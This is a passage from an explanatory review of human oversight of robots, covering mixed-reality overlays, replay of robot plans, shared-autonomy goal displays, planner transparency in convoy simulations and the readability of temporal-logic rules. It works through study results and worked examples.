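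More generally, people's confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. They were about as confident with no indicator as with the blocks on the table. Maria might never think to check what the robot can see, because she has no doubt about it.

The indicators correct only a false belief about where the camera is pointing. They would not show Maria whether the robot had recognised what was in front of it, so it could still have labelled a mug inside the blocks a "vase". A robot that keeps a scene graph also remembers things it is no longer looking at, so it would probably be more useful to shade the parts of the kitchen it has never mapped or hasn't looked at since yesterday.

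### Replaying the plan to find what went wrong

Once Maria knows that a plan will fail, she still has to find the cause. Gad tested whether people could spot a failing plan and find the cause by watching a virtual robot carry out the plan on a real table. The robot was supposed to put a blue cube in a marked position and stack a red cube on top. A row of boxes listed the steps, such as "Grasp Cube Blue", and pressing a box replayed that step. The virtual arm couldn't lift real cubes, so coloured slabs appeared at the target to show what it would have placed there.

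Four people each watched ten runs, seven of them faulty. The faults covered most of the ways in which a robot can fetch the wrong cup:

| Type of fault | What people saw |
|---|---|
| The actions don't match the plan | The robot stacks the cubes in the wrong order, or puts the blue cube where the red one was |
| Bad execution | The gripper opens too early, or never closes |
| Wrong positions in the data | The robot puts the blue cube in the wrong place, or reaches for the red cube where there isn't one |
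| Bad plan | The step for grasping the blue cube is missing |

Participants identified 97% of the failures, missing only about one out of 28 chances in total. They reportedly also recognised the successful runs. They said they probably wouldn't have found the failures without the tools, but the study had no condition without the overlay or the replay to test this. They had also watched a successful run first, so they knew exactly what the result should look like.

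The best evidence for replay is the case that gave people trouble, in which the robot stacked the cubes in the wrong order. The robot moved smoothly and finished with a neat pile. People noticed that it had picked up the red cube while the box labeled the step as grasping the blue one only when they replayed the steps and compared them with the list. A single viewing would be less likely to reveal this sort of mistake because every movement looks competent.

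The thesis also reports that participants identified the exact failure 97% of the time. The questionnaire asked for "successful" or "failure" and left space for optional comments, so this presumably means that they described what went wrong. Such a description doesn't always identify the cause. The blue cube ends up in the wrong place if the gripper opens too early, which requires a repair to the gripper's control, but also if the target position in the data is wrong, which requires changing only one entry. To tell which happened, a user would want to see the robot's target position drawn on the table next to the correct one.

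The real cubes made one fault much easier to see. When the data gave the wrong position for the red cube, the virtual gripper reached for a spot away from the real cube. If the program had drawn a virtual cube at that position, as Gad had originally planned, the grasp would have looked correct.

All the failures happened in the virtual robot. A preview can reveal a missing step or a wrong position if the real robot will use the same plan and data, but it can't show whether the real gripper will slip.

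### When the drawing doesn't line up

Comparing an overlay with the real scene works only if the overlay is in the right place. Some participants who judged the arm's movements complained that the drawn path was not always aligned with the robot. Rosen and colleagues did not measure the misalignment or its effect on accuracy. If the headset's estimate of the direction it is facing is wrong by one degree, a drawing two metres away will be about 3.5 cm out of place. That error could make a path that would clip the kettle by 2 cm appear to miss it, or make a safe path appear to hit it.

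Misalignment also makes a real fault harder to recognise. In Ikeda and Szafir's *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists*, 24 roboticists programmed a small wheeled robot using a headset, a flat map or RViz, a standard program that draws a robot's data in 3D on a monitor. One headset user discovered that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong and that it needed a restart. An overlay ought to expose this sort of false belief. But if Maria sees an outline floating beside her mug, she can't tell whether the robot has the mug in the wrong place or the headset has drawn the outline in the wrong place. One remedy would be to draw an outline around the robot too. If that outline fits and the mug's doesn't, the fault is more likely to be in the robot's record of the mug.

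The headset in the arm experiment also made depth hard to judge, because it did not hide virtual objects behind real ones. A part of the path that ran behind a tower of blocks appeared in front of it, and people had to work out the true depth by other means, such as walking around the table. The headset's graphics covered only a small part of the wearer's view. Neither HoloLens study separates the errors caused by these limits from those people would have made anyway.

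Parts of an overlay can also hide each other. One RViz user in Ikeda and Szafir's study couldn't see the robot's current path because the old ones were still on the screen. Sometimes the model of the robot covered the next points on its route, and one person never realised that the program displayed them. Eight of the 24 participants asked for a way to preview the robot's route before it set off and to replay what it had done. The headset didn't clearly help people complete more tasks. Five of its eight users completed the first task, compared with six using RViz and four using the flat map, and five in each group completed the second.

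People can also miss events in the room because they are looking at the graphics. According to I3T Lab's *New Publication* (2025), an announcement from a Duke University laboratory, 30 volunteers performed CPR in simulated emergencies with guidance from an augmented-reality display. Those who lost awareness of their surroundings tended to spend more time looking at the virtual content. The study didn't involve a robot or prove that the display caused the lapses, but a supervisor focused on a robot's displayed path could similarly overlook a child walking into the kitchen.

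People watching the robot can also miss error messages on their computer. Two of the eight headset users in the debugging study disliked switching between the headset and their computer. One of them had turned round to watch the robot and stood waiting for it to move, unaware that the program had stopped with an error shown on the computer screen behind them.

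## A shared-control arm: showing one inferred goal or all of them

When Maria steers a robot arm with shared autonomy, the software infers her goal from her joystick commands and helps move the arm towards it. If it infers the wrong mug, the arm can go there even though she is steering, and the inference may change several times during one reach. A display could show her only the top-ranked goal, or every candidate with a confidence score.

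*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on a real arm. Liu and colleagues had conveyed the inferred goal through the arm's motion. Belsare and colleagues left the controller unchanged and conveyed the goal on a screen or through speech.

### Pushing towards one mug and moving towards another

Their controller, VOSA, comes from Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. A camera on the arm's wrist finds the objects in view, and each one becomes a candidate goal *g* with a score:

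score(g) = 0.3 × (agreement with the joystick) + 0.7 × e^(−distance to g)

Agreement is 1 if the person pushes fully towards the object, 0 if they push at right angles to it and −1 if they push directly away. The candidate with the highest score becomes the inferred goal. The controller then blends two commands:

u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is a step towards the inferred goal, and u is what the arm does. The weight α rises with the top score but never exceeds 0.8, so the person always has some control.

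Suppose the white mug is 20 cm straight ahead of the gripper, and the blue one is 30 cm to the left and 40 cm ahead. Maria pushes the joystick straight at the blue mug. With distances in metres, the scores are:

| Maria's joystick | Score for white | Score for blue | Inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed straight at the blue mug | 0.81 | 0.72 | White |
| Pushed directly left | 0.57 | 0.60 | Blue |
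| Released | 0.57 | 0.42 | White |

In the first row, Maria is aiming perfectly and the controller still infers the white mug, because it is nearer and lies in a similar direction. If α is at its maximum, the blended command, written as (left, forward), is

0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.12, 0.96)

For every 8 cm forward, Maria asks for 6 cm to the left and gets 1 cm. Without a display, she might think the arm is sluggish and keep pushing the same way. If a screen showed a box around the white mug, she would have a reason to push directly left, which changes the inferred goal.

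### Six conditions and two tasks

The researchers recruited 25 people on a university campus. Each person did both tasks under all six conditions in the table below, after practising with each one. In the shelving task, they put drinks bottles on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they had to move a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can, in that order, from a desk cluttered with six objects into recycling bins. The last two columns of the table show which condition people preferred.

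| Condition | What the person saw or heard | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Nothing; the joystick alone moved the arm | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance, no display | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the inferred goal on a tablet | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidates, with names and scores, coloured from red (low) to green (high) | 52% | 16% |
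| Sparse speech | The object's name, whenever the inferred goal changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | The names and scores of candidates above 40% | 0% | 8% |

After the arm had grasped an object, the displays showed the places where it might put the object down in the same way. The controller was identical in all five assisted conditions, so differences between them should come from how people steered.

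### What the displays changed

The main measure was alignment, the share of time that the inferred goal matched the one the task called for. In both tasks, all four displays significantly improved alignment over assistance without a display. Alignment did not differ significantly among the four, so the rich displays had no clear advantage over the sparse ones.

This is probably because Maria already knows which mug she wants. To notice that the controller has inferred the wrong one, she only has to compare her goal with its top candidate. The score of the third-ranked object doesn't help with that comparison.

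The second measure, "corrective inputs", also fell with every display. The name is misleading, because the researchers actually counted how often the controller's inferred goal switched during a trial. They argue that fewer switches mean people needed to correct the arm less. But suppose the controller starts with the white mug when Maria wants the blue one. If she steers it to the blue mug, that counts as one switch, whereas if she never notices and it brings her the white mug, the count is zero, which is a better score.

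The rise in alignment makes it unlikely that people were simply accepting wrong goals. Together, the two measures suggest that the displays helped people get the controller onto the right goal and keep it there. A detection rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody recorded how many wrong inferences each person noticed or how often someone resisted a correct one.

Trust rose significantly only with the sparse visual display in sorting, where it averaged 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56 without a display. In shelving, average trust rose almost as much, from 4.40 to 5.28, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. So I wouldn't conclude that the display builds trust only in cluttered scenes.

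### Was anyone overloaded?

The preferences suggest that the rich visual display became too much in the cluttered sorting task. Thirteen of the 25 people chose it for shelving but only four for sorting, while the number choosing the sparse one rose from six to twelve. These preferences aren't enough to show information overload, because neither alignment nor switching got significantly worse with the rich displays, though a study of 25 people could have missed a small loss.

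One participant liked the confidence scores in shelving but in sorting "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". This person probably lost little by ignoring them, since the greenest box still marked the inferred goal. The rich visual display includes everything in the sparse one, and people can ignore the additional information.

People can't skip speech in the same way. Another participant found the rich speech "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". On average, though, even rich speech improved alignment compared with having no display.

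*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) reported a similar result when it compared four ways of showing people information while they controlled robots. Participants rated the four differently for the amount and clarity of information, but their task performance did not differ significantly.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) also found that people were divided over spoken detail. Twelve people followed a robot guide dog that described obstacles. The first version spoke every three seconds, the second added the planned route, and the third also used more camera frames and spoke every two seconds. The second version had the highest average satisfaction rating, 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for the first and 3.26 for the third.

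The third version changed both the content and the frequency, so the study can't show which bothered people. Sighted participants wearing eye masks found that version excessive, but the two participants who were blind or visually impaired did not report being overloaded. Two people are very few, but a designer who tested only sighted volunteers might have removed information that blind users wanted. The same caution applies to the joystick study, which notes that people with motor impairments still need to test the displays.

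### When more information did help

In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) found that showing the goal alone was not enough. Their 27 participants wore headsets while steering a robot arm to grasp objects. One group saw no visualisation, the second saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and the third saw the sphere and the arm's planned path.

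| | No visualisation | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement in which people gave no commands | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Rated predictability (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Only the combination of goal and path differed significantly from no visualisation. This contradicts the later result less directly than it seems to. The extra information was about how the arm would reach its goal, and the researchers note that a sensible path may first lead away from the object. A person who knows only the goal could mistake this detour for an error. Brooks and Szafir also measured how readily people let the controller take over, which is good only if the controller has the right goal.

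*REX* (2024) also found that short explanations were often inadequate when robots changed their plans to deal with a conflict. If the robot gave only a high-level explanation, in 45.8% of responses people said it was not enough for them to fully accept the change.

The clearest benefit of extra detail appeared in a task where people did not know the right answer. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings for gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. Its advice was right 70% of the time. The sparsest display gave the robot's report and its advice, the middle one added a bar showing the level of danger measured by the robot's sensors, and the richest added seven thermal images from inside the building.

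The researchers analysed data from 196 people and scored each choice of armour by the time lost because of it. People chose best with the thermal images and worst with the sparsest display, but they also took longest to decide with the images. When software chose among the three displays based on its estimates of each person's trust and workload, decision quality and decision time both fell between those for the sparsest and richest displays.

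The experiment measured a trade-off between speed and accuracy with a robot that was often wrong. The images helped because people could look for gunmen themselves, whereas they could only decide whether to trust a confidence score.

This experiment builds on one that Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) reported in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. In the earlier experiment, some participants heard only the robot's conclusion, while others also heard its confidence or its sensor readings. According to *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), which reanalyses the data, better explanations were associated with better decisions when the robot had a faulty camera.

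### Near ties and missing goals

Maria usually needs to see only the top candidate, except when two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose she has pushed directly left and the controller infers that she wants the blue mug. The sparse display puts a box around it, so she lets go of the joystick. Her command then no longer counts towards the scores, so the nearer white mug takes the lead again (the last row of the table of scores) and the arm turns towards it.

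If a rich display converted the scores into percentages, it would have shown 51% for the blue mug and 49% for the white one, giving her a reason to keep steering. The rich speech might not have helped if there had been more mugs. Because the percentages add up to 100, at most two candidates can be above its 40% threshold, and with three mugs at 33% each the robot would say nothing.

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) showed people the controller's confidence in each goal as percentages. People gave fewer commands with the percentages than without them, both in an online study with 25 participants and with a real arm and ten participants, so letting go of the controls is a realistic reaction. The researchers conclude that people intervene more when the controller is wrong and let go when it is right, but they report statistics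 only for the overall drop in commands, not separately for wrong and right inferences.

Hoegerman and colleagues then changed the controller to treat a released joystick as a sign that its displayed goal is correct. With this change, 12 people completed kitchen tasks with fewer commands. The assumption is reasonable while Maria is watching, but she might let go because her phone rang.

Software can look for near ties itself, so that the person doesn't have to watch percentages. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, calculate how much the robot's next move could cost:

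C = Σ b(g) × [Q_g(best move for g) − Q_g(robot's move)]

The sum runs over all candidate goals, b(g) is the probability of goal *g*, and Q_g is how good a move is if *g* is the true goal. Suppose two mugs are equally likely and the arm is heading between them. When the arm is far from the shelf, this path might lose 0.1 points whichever mug is right, so C is 0.1. Close to the shelf, it might lose 2 points, so C is 2. When C passes a threshold, a wristband squeezes the person's wrist and vibrates to suggest which way to steer, for example up or down.

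Ten people tried this while playing a computer game that kept them from watching the arm constantly. They spent less time steering with the wristband and a headset showing the likely goals than with either device alone or with a screen showing the probabilities and text alerts. The method can't detect a mistake made with high confidence. If the controller assigns 95% probability to the wrong mug and is moving the arm straight toward it, a possible loss of 4 points adds only 0.2 to C.

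Percentages would not show that a goal is missing from the list either. In the 2025 study of VOSA, 18 people also used an older kind of controller that worked from a fixed list of objects. For one task, the researchers left the target off the list and placed it behind two listed objects. The controller kept inferring one or the other with high confidence, and people had to steer against it throughout. One participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Average frustration was 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when people steered without help.

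The controller in that task had no display. A sparse one would have shown a box on the wrong object, or a box jumping between the two, which might have encouraged people to push harder. With boxes around all the candidates, people could have seen, even without scores, that the target had no box and that no amount of steering would make the controller choose it. Belsare and colleagues' rich visual display added the other boxes, the names and the scores at once, so their experiment can't show which additions people found useful and which they found to be clutter.

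## Operators of unmanned vehicles: catching a planner's wrong recommendation

People directing a group of unmanned vehicles use planning software because the best route is hard to work out, but they still have to notice when the software recommends a bad one. Maria can tell that an arm is heading for the wrong mug because she knows which one she wants, whereas these operators often don't have the right answer in mind. They need something to check the recommendation against, such as a message that the planner hasn't taken into account.

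### What, why and what next

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a display can show about an automated planner into three levels. The levels build on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Level 1 shows the planner's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds the planner's reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcome the planner expects, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

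Suppose the software managing a three-vehicle convoy recommends leaving the main road. With invented details, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn off at checkpoint 4 and take the eastern road | Whether the convoy should be going that way at all |
| 2 | There may be a bomb on the main road, and all three vehicles can use the eastern one | Whether the bomb is still there, and whether the eastern road is really passable |
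| 3 | The convoy will arrive 12 minutes late, with an 85% chance of getting through safely | Whether the delay matters, and how far to rely on the forecast |

Suppose headquarters has just reported that engineers removed the bomb. An operator who sees only level 1 has to remember the message and work out that it affects this turn. At level 2, the display shows the belief that the message contradicts. The planning is sound but one entry in the record is false, as when a mug is labelled "vase".

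Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three levels. They suggest that the proposed action and the expected outcome may be enough when time is short. In the convoy example, though, that shorter display would have left out the line about the bomb, which the operator needs to catch the mistake.

They also warn against expecting trust to rise with transparency. A good display should make people trust an unreliable planner less. The aim is for people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Accepting bad advice counts as misuse, and rejecting good advice as disuse.

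Level 3 is the hardest to design because people interpret probabilities poorly. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds increase from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of bare percentages, such as a wide margin around a route whose execution is uncertain. They concede that the research is "anything but clear" about the best method.

### Choosing between two plans

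In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people who gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the preferred plan was wrong because the software lacked some information, such as the commander's intent. An operator who always chose the preferred plan would therefore have been right in 62.5% of missions.

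People chose better as the display showed more information. Their trust in the software and their usability ratings also rose, while their workload and response times did not increase. The rise in trust is slightly odd, because the software was wrong equally often no matter how much the display showed.

Later experiments looked more closely at uncertainty. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), the software helped people defend a base with a team of vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier evaluation of such an interface, found that people performed better when the display included uncertainty but seemed to find the interface less usable. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) likewise concludes that transparency generally helps performance, usability and trust, but that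 showing uncertainty may harm usability and trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports a milder result, that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further.

A designer who relied on the questionnaires might well remove the information about uncertainty, which apparently helped operators choose. People may simply dislike being told that a recommendation is uncertain.

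### A detour, with and without a reason

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that come closer than most to measuring whether people catch a planner's mistakes. The researchers counted both the bad suggestions people accepted and the good ones they rejected.

In the first experiment, 60 people, mostly students, each supervised a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone as it moved through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and messages from a commander confirmed a danger or reported that it had cleared. When the convoy approached a marked area, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the person accepted or rejected it. Over three missions of about half an hour, 6 of RoboLeader's 18 suggestions were wrong.

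Participants also had to watch camera feeds for armed enemies, answer the commander's questions and ignore messages meant for other units. A message arrived about every 30 seconds.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group received only the suggestion to change route. The second also received the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third received both, plus the age of the information behind the reason, such as one hour. The detection rates, false alarm rates and sensitivities below come from the groups' averages, so they are approximate.

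| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Detection rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving people a short reason cut the number of bad suggestions they accepted by about two thirds. The false alarm rate hardly changed, so the reasons helped people tell bad suggestions from good ones rather than just making them reject more suggestions. Six of the 20 people who got no reasons accepted every bad suggestion they received.

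Adding the age of the information undid most of the gain. The group given only the reason accepted significantly fewer bad suggestions than either of the other groups. The scores for all 18 decisions show a much weaker version of the same pattern: 14.1 without a reason, 15.7 with the reason alone, and 14.7 with both the reason and the age. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12. On these scores, the benefit of a reason narrowly missed statistical significance, and the loss from adding the age was not significant.

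The group that caught the most mistakes trusted RoboLeader least and rated it lowest for usability, presumably because they had seen more of its errors.

### Did complacency come back?

Wright and colleagues had predicted that showing people too much of RoboLeader's reasoning would overload them, and they say that it did. Their later explanation is more specific. Participants knew what the age of a report meant, but nobody had told them how to use it, for example to judge whether a danger reported six hours ago was still a danger. The researchers argue that people deferred to RoboLeader when faced with a detail they couldn't interpret.

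The researchers counted every acceptance of a bad suggestion as "complacency", so the term covers both people who clicked without reading and people who read everything and got it wrong. The first group needs a reason to look, and the second needs a clearer display.

Decision times offer a way to separate them, since a complacent person should decide quickly. People shown the reason and its age took an average of 7.9 seconds to accept a bad suggestion and 8.1 seconds to reject one, so there was little sign of haste. The group shown only the reason was the quickest to accept bad suggestions, at 6.1 seconds, and accepted the fewest.

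Overload isn't a very good explanation either, because people would probably have noticed if they had too much information. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw only the reason.

The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from the commander's questions. The group that saw the age of the report did best on questions about what was around the convoy, significantly better than the group that saw only the reason. They may have left the route to RoboLeader and turned their attention elsewhere. A companion analysis, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, used eye movements to try to distinguish complacency from faulty processing of information. Wright and colleagues point out that eye movements can be ambiguous too,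 because a long look at one spot can mean deep thought or daydreaming.

Another possible explanation is caution. The researchers had told participants that the detour was always at least as safe as the original road. Accepting a needless detour was a minor mistake, so someone who couldn't make sense of an old report had a good reason to play safe. Their choices alone would not distinguish this caution from complacency.

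The experiment added only one detail to one message, so it doesn't show that people can have "too much" reasoning in general. In the 2014 model, the age of information belongs at level 3, because it affects how reliable a forecast is. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and others that used the age of information, along with sensor conditions, to colour each source green, yellow or red. Demanding tasks hurt people's performance less when they had these colours. A red marker lets an operator see that a source is now unreliable without having to work it out from a label such as "six hours old". Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of label directly, but the experiment would be easy to run.

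### When the map showed both routes

In the second experiment, another 60 people did the same task with more information. The map now marked possible dangers on the detour as well as on the main road, and RoboLeader's reasons now covered each danger on either route and how much weight it had carried in the recommendation.

| | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
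| Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Detection rate | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

This time, showing people the reasons did not significantly change how many bad suggestions they accepted or how many good ones they rejected. The group that also saw the age of the reports accepted the most bad suggestions, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

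Participants who were given no reasons for the software's suggestions accepted 3.25 bad ones on average in the first experiment and 1.00 in the second. Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency, even when the software explains nothing.

In the same comparison, false alarms also rose, with people rejecting more than four times as many good suggestions, 3.75 against 0.85. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the apparent improvement came from people rejecting suggestions more readily, and their total score fell slightly, from 14.1 to 13.2 out of 18.

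The change in readiness makes sense given what the map showed. When people knew nothing about the detour except that it was safe, they leaned towards taking it. When the map also showed dangers on the detour, staying on the main road looked more attractive. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, though, because each had different participants and weighing two routes is harder than judging one.

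The extra information had other drawbacks. People shown no reasons took 11.1 seconds to decide on a bad suggestion in the second experiment, compared with 7.6 in the first. The group shown the most reasoning also spotted significantly fewer enemies in the camera feeds. Questions about the route alone would not have revealed this. A supervisor with a more detailed display may judge plans as well as before but miss what is happening in the room.

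In the first experiment, people who were good at rotating shapes in their heads gained more from the short reason. In the second, people with less working memory accepted more bad suggestions. Scores on a questionnaire designed to measure how prone someone is to complacency didn't predict how many bad suggestions people rejected in the first experiment. In the second, people who scored as prone to complacency rejected more good advice and trusted RoboLeader less.

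### Why the studies disagree

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload with fuller displays, and neither convoy experiment found a significant one. A 2022 systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir covered 17 experiments on transparent automation. It found a promising trend towards better situation awareness and performance without added workload, at least when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The effects varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

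The effect on trust is much less consistent. Trust rose with every level of transparency in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, but in the first convoy experiment it was lowest with a moderate amount of reasoning. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied a robot that accompanies soldiers and found that trust rose only in the group with a middle level of transparency, the reverse of the convoy result. Situation awareness and workload did not differ between the groups.

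These results conflict only if a planner's reasons are supposed to raise trust. A reason can reassure people that the software is sensible, or it can show them that the software has missed something. Which happens more often depends on the cases the experimenters wrote, so a trust score is of little use without the number of software mistakes people caught.

The kind of information the display added also matters. RoboLeader's short reason named a danger that people could look up in the commander's messages, and the thermal images in the building-search experiment also gave people something to check for themselves. The age of a report gave them nothing further to look up.

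Time pressure is another difference, and the convoy task involved less of it than the setting suggests. People had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided. With the three vehicles stopped, they could reread the reason and the commander's messages. An operator who had to decide while the vehicles kept moving might not read a long explanation at all.

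The planner's error rate may matter most for supervision. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and the preferred plan in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was wrong even more often, so people had good reason to stay alert. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff, Tatasciore, Loft and others varied the reliability of a program that recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. When its advice was more transparent, people decided faster and more accurately, with a lower workload. Transparency also stopped people from needlessly rejecting the less reliable version's advice, but not from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one.

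That last result is discouraging for household robots, which nobody will buy unless they are usually right.

Most of these participants were students. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship's navigators to interpret the display of a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Professionals are a better test of such a display than students, but interpreting the display correctly is only one step towards overruling the system.

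### When the reason itself may be wrong

People in the convoy experiments had a great advantage that Maria would not have, because everything they needed to choose correctly was on the screen and the commander was always right. When RoboLeader's reason conflicted with the commander's latest message, they could rely on the message.

A robot that recognises objects with a neural network may be wrong about its reason as well as its plan. It might say it is "bringing the white mug because it is the only mug on the shelf" when that is false, and no commander will write to correct it. Maria can at least look at the shelf, but the operator of a drone several kilometres away may have only the camera feed that misled the software.

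RoboLeader's explanations were also faithful to its recommendations because the researchers wrote both, so people never saw a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. When a language model explains a learned controller's choices, the reasons it gives might be unrelated to how the controller made them.

When a planner is rarely wrong, more of a supervisor's objections are false alarms. Suppose a supervisor sustained the best performance in the first convoy experiment, catching 81% of faults with a false alarm rate of 9%. Most of their objections would be justified if one suggestion in three were wrong, but if only one in a hundred were, they would raise about eleven false alarms for every fault they caught. They would probably get tired of being wrong and object less often, which would lower the detection rate along with the false alarm rate.

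Some of this does not show up in short sessions. The three missions together took about 90 minutes and came straight after training. Participants received a new message every half minute and were accountable to a researcher. Even so, three people fell asleep during the first experiment and two during the second. The results exclude them, which is normal practice, but they were arguably the most relevant participants in a study of inattentive supervisors.

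## Temporal logic: checking a robot's written rules

A mixed-reality overlay or a justification from RoboLeader covers only one route at a time. A supervisor could instead check the rules that every plan has to obey. If Maria approved a good set of rules once, she wouldn't need to watch each delivery. Some researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and have the planner generate only movements that satisfy the rules.

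### A path that obeys the rule and loses the game

Signal temporal logic is a version for quantities that software can measure, such as distances. Suppose a robot plays capture the flag on a grid. To win, it has to fetch the flag and bring it home without getting too close to a red player. Someone gives it the rule "always stay away from red, eventually reach the flag":

G[0,20](distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,20](distance to flag < 1)

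G ("globally") means that the condition after it is true at every step in the interval, here from step 0 to step 20. F ("finally") means that the condition is true at least once in the interval, and ∧ means "and". Here is a path on an invented map, with distances in squares:

| Step | Robot's position | Distance to red | Distance to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | Halfway | 3 | 4 |
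| 8 | On the flag | 7 | 0 |
| 9 to 20 | On the flag | 7 | 0 |

The robot reaches the flag at step 8 and never gets within three squares of red, so it satisfies both parts of the rule. It then stands on the flag until the game ends, and loses because it never goes home.

An obvious repair is to add "∧ F[0,20](distance to home < 1)". This changes nothing, because the robot starts at home and so meets the new condition at step 0. The return has to go inside the part about the flag:

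F[0,20](distance to flag < 1 ∧ F[0,20](distance to home < 1))

Now the robot has to be at home at some point after it reaches the flag. Someone could read every symbol in both repairs correctly and still not notice that only one of them works.

### Why an exact rule looks ideal

A formula like this has one meaning and applies to every path the robot might take. If the planner produces only paths that satisfy the formula, the display is also faithful, because the supervisor reads the same rule that constrains the robot. Each number stands for something a person can name, such as a distance or a time limit.

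Many researchers have called such rules "interpretable". For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a decade of publications and found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. Three of the papers cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers were confusing having a precise meaning with being interpretable to people.

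### Would this rule always win?

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person saw 30 pairings of a rule and a capture-the-flag map, drawn at random from a pool of 60, and judged whether a robot that followed the rule would always win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no path could satisfy it, or that it allowed a path that lost.

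The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Some appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants earned more money for each correct answer.

On average, they got 45% right. Guessing at random among three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the cases in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

People called rules valid much more often than invalid, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning path and stopped once they found it. The flag rule above would pass that check, since many of the paths that satisfy it also bring the flag home.

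These results don't measure how often people detect losing rules. A participant who rejected a losing rule as impossible to satisfy was counted as wrong, although a supervisor who did this would still have stopped the robot.

The format made no significant difference to people's accuracy, though they tended to prefer the English text. That text replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar notation can't have been the main problem.

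People also couldn't tell when they were wrong. Their confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not they were right. A supervisor who rereads only the rules they feel unsure about would therefore miss many of the bad ones.

### Drawing example paths

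*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules for a simpler game, in which the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from red. This time, participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

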